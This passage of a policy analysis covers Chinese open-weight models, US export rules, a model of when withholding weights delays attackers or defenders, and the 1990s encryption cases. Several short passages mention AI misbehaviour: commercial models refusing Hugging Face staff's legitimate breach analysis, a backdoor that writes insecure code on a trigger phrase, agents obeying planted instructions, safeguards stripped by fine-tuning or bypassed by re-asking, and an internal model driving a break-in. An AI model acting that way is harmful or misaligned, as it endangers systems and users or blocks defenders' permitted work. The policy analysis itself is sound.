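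One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can keep trying. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Each attempt in the test could use up to 100 million tokens. That would cost at most $1,500 at Moonshot's prices, and probably far less, because most of an agent's input is repeated text that Moonshot bills at a tenth of the normal rate. However, failed attempts against a real company might alert its defenders.

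The reassuring part of the assessment was out of date within two months. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided in April was too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite this finding in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which their Republican chairs published on 20 November. The report adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, rated the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That rating doesn't cover closed models such as Mythos Preview, and the developer that made the comparison competes with Z.ai, though a five-month delay is consistent with AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months.

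The chairs also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### Why export controls do not reach published weights

An American company that downloads K3 imports it, and export controls do not apply to imports. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did not need Washington's permission to publish K3. The letter that stopped Fable 5 worked because Anthropic was under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction and could switch the model off. Moonshot can close its own service, but other people's copies of K3 would keep working.

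Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, an American platform used worldwide. But *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that two Chinese legal scholars concluded in June that posting weights there counts as publication, which American export rules generally exempt.

Congress could remove the exemption and order Hugging Face to take K3 down. That would make the model harder to get for people who had not yet downloaded it, but the file fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, and anyone who has it can share it. China also has its own platforms, such as AtomGit. They help explain the download count for Chinese open models, which had passed 10 billion by July according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

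Once a Chinese model is out, Washington can mainly regulate who uses it in the United States.

### Barring Chinese models from government and critical systems

The House chairs chose the narrowest kind of restriction. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

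The chairs' main argument is a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think a model would be harder to remove than a radio mast, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

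The companies the committees investigated rely on such models. Airbnb uses one modified version of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

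The comparison with Huawei is weaker on espionage. Airbnb keeps its copies of the models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so no supplier can cut them off from the models they already have.

The remaining risk is that a model behaves badly. For example, a developer could train it to write insecure code only when a rare phrase appears, and ordinary testing would probably miss that. This risk is reason enough to choose another supplier for a system that controls a power grid or handles military planning. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, doubts that utilities would do so voluntarily, because they "ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

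A bar on government use also avoids most of the legal problems of a ban, because the government is choosing its own suppliers. But it would be hard to define. An American company might further train a Qwen model for two years, until little of its behaviour resembled the original. The rule's drafters would have to decide whether that model counts as Chinese, and whether Thinking Machines' Inkling does, given that its fine-tuning began with Kimi data. Contractors would also need to know which models are in the software they buy. Even a well-drafted rule would not affect people who don't supply the government, such as the attacker in South Korea.

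Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, objected that action against Chinese models would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an obvious interest in saying so, but the House chairs themselves found no American open-weight alternative at the price and performance that companies want.

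### A wider ban

Cheung and Wang note that by July some people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models by country of origin. The Huawei argument can also support such a ban, since private companies hold sensitive data too and replacing models becomes more expensive the longer companies build on them. The State Department has added a political argument, saying that Chinese models censor dissent and promote Beijing's views. China's embassy in London called this claim baseless and malicious, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

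A ban on a file that anyone can download would be hard to defend and enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said it could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Daniel Remler of CNAS said the administration may worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models. A company that obeyed the ban would also have to compete with foreign rivals that still used K3. Axios said a ban would likely protect American developers at home but lose them users abroad.

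A ban would do little to reduce Chinese developers' influence unless other governments joined it. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* describes such a boycott as hard to agree on and harder to enforce. Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen, and the loss of Fable 5 in June gave other countries a reason to do the same.

American science would probably suffer most from a ban. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in the United States and China mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. Scientists who study how models work internally need the weights, which American developers rarely publish for their best models. Under a ban without a research exemption, scientists in the United States could not repeat experiments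 on K3 published in Europe or China, or check Chinese models for hidden behaviour.

### Testing and labelling

Tech Policy Press proposes the same pre-deployment tests for every model, wherever it comes from, instead of a boycott. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and approved auditors would certify the models that meet them.

This has the advantage of judging a model by what it does. When CAISI tested agents in 2025, those running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A company would find this useful to know before giving an agent access to its email, and could not learn it from a label that said only "made in China."

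The K3 tests show that governments can evaluate a foreign model quickly but can do little with the result. The two institutes finished a week after the announcement, while Moonshot still had sole control of the weights, but neither could delay the release. A certificate would also cover only the original file, and according to the House chairs, removing the safeguards from an open model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Based on the July results, K3 might fail a cyber standard because it assisted with attacks. A hotel chain that used K3 to answer guests could then lose it, while criminals kept using it.

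The House chairs also want an AI "bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a standard for where companies get those models. Evidence from Sweden supports telling users about a model's origin. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese state's guidance of public opinion from them. Europeans could therefore encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model.

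Companies may also avoid mentioning Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found mentions of them in papers by researchers at American companies but almost never in American patents, and suspect that lawyers' caution is part of the reason. A disclosure rule would fill that gap at little cost to large companies. Small companies might not know which models their suppliers used, and a dishonest supplier can rename a model. If disclosure carried a stigma, some companies would drop good models to avoid questions.

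### Funding American open models

Most proposals to restrict Chinese models come with a plan to replace them. The first group of recommendations in the House report is headed "Build the American Alternative". The Energy Department has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for science, and Nvidia and other technology companies have argued in a public letter that American leadership depends on widely used open models. The argument may still be right even though Nvidia would benefit, since users need chips to run the models.

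Supporters point out that a good American model would give Airbnb a reason to switch without a ban. Researchers could use it freely, and allies would have a non-Chinese fallback. It would also address the complaint in FDD (2026), a brief from Montgomery's think tank, that Washington's abrupt reversals over access to American models had driven more American firms to Chinese ones.

The cost would recur with every generation of models. Moonshot and its rivals can release new models within months, and an American model that fell behind would lose its users. The House chairs say that state funds and subsidised computing are helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. An American company that gave away its best model would forgo much of the revenue that pays for the next one, so the government would probably have to keep paying.

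Chinese developers and criminals could also use American open weights. An American model only as capable as the best Chinese open model would add little to what they already had. A stronger one would attract more users but give attackers new capabilities. Washington could ask developers to match the best open models without exceeding them, and to test each model before release, but the most capable Chinese release would then determine how dangerous an American release could be.

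### What the study of China's open ecosystem measured

Critics of chip controls sometimes argue that the controls pushed China towards open models. Jin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They studied GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around the time of four American policies: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

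The paper counted "forks", copies of a project that programmers make to work on it. In the weeks around the events, forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week among developers it associated with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. It also compared these projects with projects unrelated to language models, to allow for a general rise in Chinese activity.

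The weakest part of the analysis is how it assigned forks to countries. It counted forks made at or before hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records time in UTC, so if the analysis used those hours, the Chinese group covers the working day in China, India and Europe, and the morning in New York. The Chinese group also covers 18 hours of the day and the American group six, so a surge spread evenly around the clock would look three times as large in the Chinese group. The measured difference was almost twelvefold, so the unequal hours alone do not explain it, but an increase among Indian or European programmers could account for part of it.

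Other events may have mattered too. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls, and programmers had reason to copy related projects regardless of the controls. With only four events, one such coincidence can considerably affect the average.

The study also found that after October 2022, the number of Chinese papers on running AI with less computing power grew relative to the number of American papers. Some of this shift may reflect the overall growth of Chinese AI research, because the study compared the number of papers rather than their share of each country's output.

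Even a perfect count of forks would show only how programmers used open projects, not why Moonshot or DeepSeek decided to publish weights. The study therefore cannot establish that American controls caused China's turn to openness, and Jin and colleagues describe the two only as "associated". They also note that Chinese policy encouraged open collaboration as early as 2015, long before the chip controls.

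### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Controls play a smaller, indirect role in Chinese executives' own explanations. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its managers' minds by showing that a free model could make them famous and still bring in paying customers. In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's closed service.

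Scarce computing power gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. A company that publishes its weights can reach users it lacks the computing power to serve, because those users supply the chips. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* describes this as moving the cost to client countries. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to a published model, which makes it easier to do without Nvidia.

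The Chinese government has further reasons to favor open weights. Its ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data. Officials also hope the models will bring influence abroad. One Chinese law professor wrote that countries which adopt them will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to Xinhua. But downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for millions of customers.

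### Whether they will stay open

Several of these reasons weaken as a developer catches up. A company with the third-best model gains publicity by giving it away, but one with the best model could charge for it. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. Chinese media reported a dispute in January between Alibaba engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted the revenue. But in July the company promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

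K3's licence is a compromise. Moonshot gives the model away but wants a deal with large companies that resell access to it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* judged it uncertain whether such business strategies are viable in the long term. If investors or the state stop covering developers' losses, they may publish smaller models and keep their flagships closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 Max.

Beijing could also limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others in June and early July to discuss such limits, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). The article's three anonymous sources did not know whether any limits would take effect, and two said the limits might apply only to future models.

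Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, has proposed one version of such limits. Basic open-source technology would need only registration. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay unpublished. Huang Li, another scholar, wants to ban the publication of any model that could help design biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's ban would seem to cover Z.ai's September model.

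None of this was law by August, when Cheung and Wang described it as a conversation among scholars that was gaining support. Moonshot published K3 three weeks after the talks became public, and Z.ai published its more dangerous model in September. Beijing evidently still saw more benefit than risk. One reason, according to a senior engineer at Z.ai, is that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with these models, and the United States, which has enough, has stronger models of its own. That reasoning depends on an American lead. At parity, a Chinese developer that published its best model could give American agencies a capability they lacked.

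The House chairs worry both that China will flood the market with free models and that it will later cut off access. A cut-off would hurt American companies slowly, as the weights they already had became outdated. It would also keep the most dangerous Chinese weights away from criminals and small states, which no American rule can do. Partly for that reason, The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that rules for open-weight models are an unusually promising area for the two governments to coordinate.

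## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can decide who gets them and when. Developers withhold weights to slow misuse and give defenders time to prepare, but this also keeps the model from many of those defenders. The usual test for releasing weights is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools and other models. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2025 when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss after finding that another open model already did about as well on biology tests. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

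A spy agency and a volunteer programmer have very different alternatives to a withheld model, so even a careful comparison can mislead if it gives one answer for everyone. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) therefore measures the delay separately for each group.

### Three groups and four policies

When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or using a comparable foreign release. Opportunistic misusers lack those means and become active mainly when access is cheap and easy. Dispersed defenders are the many independent software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems, often without the money or contacts to get early access.

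Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights later. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards such as trained refusals or with almost no restrictions.

In Commey's calculations, sophisticated adversaries can always remove the safeguards. The safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. These figures and the rates below are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured.

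### How long each group waits

Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so these adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders wait about 1.43.

Early access counts for more than late access, and Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group that finds a substitute at time T and keeps it has a total discounted access of

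∫ₜ₌T^∞ e^(−ρt) dt = e^(−ρT) / ρ.

T is random, with probability density λe^(−λT). Averaging over all possible waits gives

A = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λT) × (e^(−ρT) / ρ) dT = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A is 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, for adversaries and about 1.90 for defenders. A group that had the model from the first day would get 1/ρ, or about 2.86. Withholding the model thus leaves adversaries ahead of defenders by 0.18 discounted years, or about two months. The advantage goes to whichever group finds substitutes faster.

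A government may care more about a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If full use of the model counts as 1, an immediate release raises the group's expected capability at that point by the same amount.

| Group | Rate λ | Average wait in years | Discounted access if withheld | Added by release, at one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.09 | 0.39 |
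| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | near 0 | very long | near 0 | near 1 |

### Why a gain for defenders does not settle the matter

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, but opportunists gain about twice as much as defenders. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's baseline sets the model's usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which narrows the gap between their one-year gains to about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release, because the model is five times as useful to them.

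If the rates are the other way round, so that defenders can easily buy a comparable service while adversaries struggle to get one, release mostly helps adversaries. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 0.22 to the defenders and 0.82 to the adversaries.

Defenders can lack access even to models they can pay for. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, whose staff then asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later identified the main driver of the break-in as an unreleased internal model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so withholding the model's weights had not prevented the attack. Commey notes, though,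 that a single incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

Commey also derives how fast sophisticated adversaries must find substitutes before release is better than controlled access. The calculation starts from the case in which they never find one. Let θ be the net loss from release in that case, divided by the total harm that adversaries would do with the model from the first day. If θ lies between 0 and 1, release is better once the adversaries' rate exceeds

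λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better when adversaries wait less than 2.9 years on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.75, release is better when the average wait is less than about 11 months. Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 lies between the two thresholds, so whether release is better at that rate depends on the size of losses that nobody has measured. If opportunistic misuse or a possible catastrophe raises θ to 1 or above, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. If θ is zero or below, release is better even if they never find one.

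### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window looks like a way to have both, but early access protects nobody until defenders have used it to fix something. For the head start to work, they must finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

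where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, an average of about five months per deployment. With that rate, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) makes a stronger case for such windows. In its model, defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and build an attack. If both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and defenders are hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brings the frequency back down to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no head start, because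 they have to keep using the older model too.

The capability estimates behind these figures come from GPT-5.1 playing five security experts, so they are not measurements either. Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer releases its model. Commey accounts for attackers getting an equivalent model elsewhere, which matters much more when foreign developers are close behind.

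Anthropic tried a defender-first release in April 2026, when its Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, as announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

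Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often have to write the fixes. Openwall (2026), a security website, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the totals at 5,087 reports and 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 still had no known patch more than five months later.

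That is a deployment rate of at most about 1.1 a year, less than half of Commey's 2.5. At 1.1, a one-year window succeeds about 47% of the time instead of 70%. The true rate could be higher, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. It could also be lower, because a released patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to check flaws and write patches, and some maintainers asked it to slow down its reports.

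The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he objected that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic now posts a hash of each finding and reveals the details when the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check that it has not changed the finding.

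### What the simulations found

Commey then compares all four policies, assuming that harm grows faster than the adversaries' advantage rather than in proportion to it. The table gives each policy's welfare score under the baseline assumptions (higher is better) and how often it ranks first across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Baseline score | Best in (% of combinations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
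| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31.3 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | 43.6 |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3 |
| Nearly unrestricted open weights | −1.96 | 6.8 |

The best baseline window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey allowed a maximum of two and warns against reading the length as a recommendation.

Opportunistic misuse affects the ranking more than the speed of sophisticated adversaries does. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary speed to 12.9% in the fastest. The size of the ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, matters at least as much as adversary speed.

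The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access nearly matches safeguarded open weights, at 32.3% against 33.4%. The simulations are stronger evidence that no policy is best everywhere than that any particular policy is best now.

### When an equal foreign model is already open

Commey finds that withholding a model can still be worthwhile when a state already has a substitute, because withholding stops opportunists. The paper does not cover a foreign open-weight model that gives every group a substitute at once. Applying its formulas to that case extends the paper's mathematical model, and the result is an illustration rather than a finding.

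Suppose a Chinese developer has published a model that equals an American one in every relevant ability, and everybody can use it. Each group's wait is then zero and its discounted access is 2.86, whatever the American developer does. Releasing the American model adds no access for adversaries, defenders or opportunists. A defender-first window can't create a head start either, because attackers already have an equal model. Withholding the American weights no longer keeps the capability from anyone, though it may still protect the developer's revenue.

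This holds only if the foreign model is as easy to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so an equally capable American model that ran on a laptop would give opportunists something new. The foreign model's weights must also be open, since the developer of a closed model can refuse customers.

The actual position is close to this case but does not fully match it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that open-weight models lag on Epoch AI's index by an amount at the upper end of AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks.

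With a five-month lag, even opportunists no longer wait indefinitely. A five-month wait removes about 14% of any group's total discounted access, whereas opportunists lose nearly all of it in Commey's baseline. The foreign release also ends any defender-first window. If adversaries keep their rate of 0.95 through other routes, a five-month window succeeds about 55% of the time at Commey's deployment rate and 31% at the slower rate of 1.1. Withholding still gives defenders time, but they have to work quickly to use it.

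### How well the assumptions hold

Commey assumes constant rates, so a group is as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in the twelfth. But with foreign releases, there may be no equal model for five months, and then anyone can download one. Assuming constant rates therefore understates the usefulness of short delays and overstates that of long ones.

The assumption that the groups find substitutes independently also fails when they all use the same foreign release. Defenders and attackers then get it on the same day, and whoever puts it to use first has the advantage. Commey tests this case separately by adding delays after publication. Immediate safeguarded release is better than the defender-first window only when defenders can build working protection from the weights sooner than attackers can build attacks.

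Substitutes for a withheld model are also usually partial, so withholding it still has some benefit. Another model may find flaws as well as Mythos 5 but be worse at exploiting them. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

Commey starts with a finished model and asks who should get it, assuming that release does not affect the race between developers. This is the assumption that matters most for relations between the United States and China. Rivals can study published weights, train them further and use them to generate data, so publishing a leading American model could speed up the next Chinese one and shorten everyone's wait in the following round.

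*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of whether developers open-source their models, finds that a larger lead over open rivals favours staying closed. A leader may even want to make the open-source community less efficient, to slow its rivals down. As parity approaches, an American company therefore has less commercial reason to withhold its weights, and withholding them also does less for security.

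### The argument over withholding weights

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that, unless governments offer a supervised alternative, restrictions push people towards unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation. Countries that can't train their own models also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Closed models can be tampered with too. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke down the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20.

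The evidence that restrictions displace risk is mostly indirect. For example, the paper cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get around workplace rules, but not that criminals who are denied a model's weights find something equally dangerous. The proposed alternative, chips that can prove what they are running, would take years to replace today's chips. The paper concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

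The main argument for withholding a model is that nobody can recall its weights once they are published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every precaution before release more important. Waiting is especially valuable when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, because testers may find out in the meantime. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that open models are safe.

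Commey includes irreversibility as a one-time penalty of 0.38 for safeguarded weights and 0.52 for nearly unrestricted ones, but these numbers are assumptions too. Someone who thinks a model could help cause a pandemic would choose a far larger number, and controlled access would then be the better choice at any speed of substitution. Safeguards may also deter less misuse than Commey's figure of 62%. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and estimated that a long simulated attack with that model cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

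A short delay can also do a lot of good, because each extra month gives people more time to patch software. Mozilla made its 271 repairs while few outsiders had a comparable model. In October, after a wave of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026) publicly reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and described more people and resources going into patching the internet.

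Each argument holds for different models. If a model is clearly more dangerous than anything people can download, withholding its weights and giving defenders early access is the better choice, even if the advantage lasts only five months. Once an equally capable open model exists, continuing to withhold them mainly hurts defenders and researchers.

That rule has a weakness, because marginal risk is measured only against what is already available. If American and Chinese developers take turns publishing models slightly better than the last, each release adds little risk, but after ten releases attackers have far more capability than they started with. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this rise, but only if both governments applied it to their own developers.

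## Published research under export rules

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish a paper on how it trained the model. U.S. export rules do not restrict such papers, even though competitors in China will read them. The rules also exempt most university research. Parity makes this policy harder to maintain, because a rival with nearly equal capabilities can use a new method almost as soon as it reads about it.

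### What the rules leave out

According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations, information falls outside the export rules once the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting it on a public website or presenting it at a conference open to anyone interested is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, as long as the author intends to make the work public if it is accepted.

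A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts such results even before publication if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect patent rights, or checks that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets. Most other limits on publication, if the researchers accept them, remove the exclusion until the limits end.

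A project also loses the fundamental research exclusion if it limits who may join the team, according to guidance from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Fundamental Research Exclusion*. A university that agreed to a sponsor's demand to keep Chinese citizens off a project could therefore need licences for its Indian and French students.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it. If a chipmaker gives a professor confidential design data, a plan to publish the project's results doesn't by itself allow the professor to share that data with a foreign student.

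Sharing technology that neither exclusion covers can be an export even if nothing leaves the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats such a "deemed export" as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so sharing it with a researcher who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers spoken and written exchanges, such as an engineer explaining a method at a whiteboard, and inspections of an item that reveal the technology.

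Technology that is subject to the rules does not always need a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that other parts of the regulations set the licence requirements, which depend on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

### A paper, code, weights and a conversation

| What a researcher shares | Outside the export rules if | Subject to them if |
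| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper on a training method | it is public, or a draft on its way to publication | the company circulates it only to chosen partners |
| Code | anyone may download it and pass it on | recipients must keep it to themselves |
| Model weights | anyone may download them and pass them on | only selected testers receive them |
| Unpublished result, told to a visiting researcher | it comes from fundamental research and the team is free to publish and means to | the company has decided to keep it secret |

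The conversation with the visitor is the hardest case to judge, because its legal status depends on plans the visitor may not know about. Suppose a visiting Chinese researcher in California learns over lunch that a small change to training halves its cost. If the speaker belongs to a university group that plans to publish the finding, nobody has exported anything. If the speaker works for a company that is keeping it secret, the speaker has exported technology to China, though the export may not have required a licence.

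Encryption software has long had to meet extra conditions under export rules, even when its code is public. Freely available model weights face no such conditions, and even the 2025 control on closed models exempted them.

The exclusions apply even to work with blacklisted institutions. BIS has confirmed that the Entity List's licence requirements do not cover a collaboration limited to fundamental research. An American professor can therefore write a paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university, but might need a licence to send that colleague a chip.

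### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

The government has tried before to make researchers get a licence to publish. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code that filled less than four printed pages, and later in plain English instructions. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him that all three needed an export licence. After Bernstein sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions.

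President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996. Under its rules, a programmer could export encryption code printed in a book but needed a licence to put the same code on a floppy disk or a public website. Officials judged whether each export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

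In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that these rules violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish code was a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts accept such licensing only with strict safeguards, including a short deadline for licensing decisions and prompt review by a judge, and the Commerce rules had neither.

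The majority stressed that it was not protecting all software. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does, so exporting it is more like shipping a device than making a speech.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion is well known for treating code as speech, but it stood for less than five months. The court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the export rules before that panel reached a decision.

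The surviving appeal ruling is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. He also worried that the rules might keep foreign students out of the class, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that national security can outweigh this protection. To restrict code, the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges did not decide whether the encryption controls met this standard, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

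*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the US Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), let anyone post free encryption source code online without a review, provided they sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. It also let American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees without a licence. It kept restrictions on countries that Washington considered sponsors of terrorism.

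It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to this. The White House announced the new policy four months after Bernstein's victory, but the bureau also wanted to simplify the rules and open foreign markets to American companies.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A paper on a training method has the strongest claim to the same protection, since even the State Department eventually let Bernstein publish his paper. Training code resembles Snuffle's source code, because other researchers read it to see exactly how a method works.

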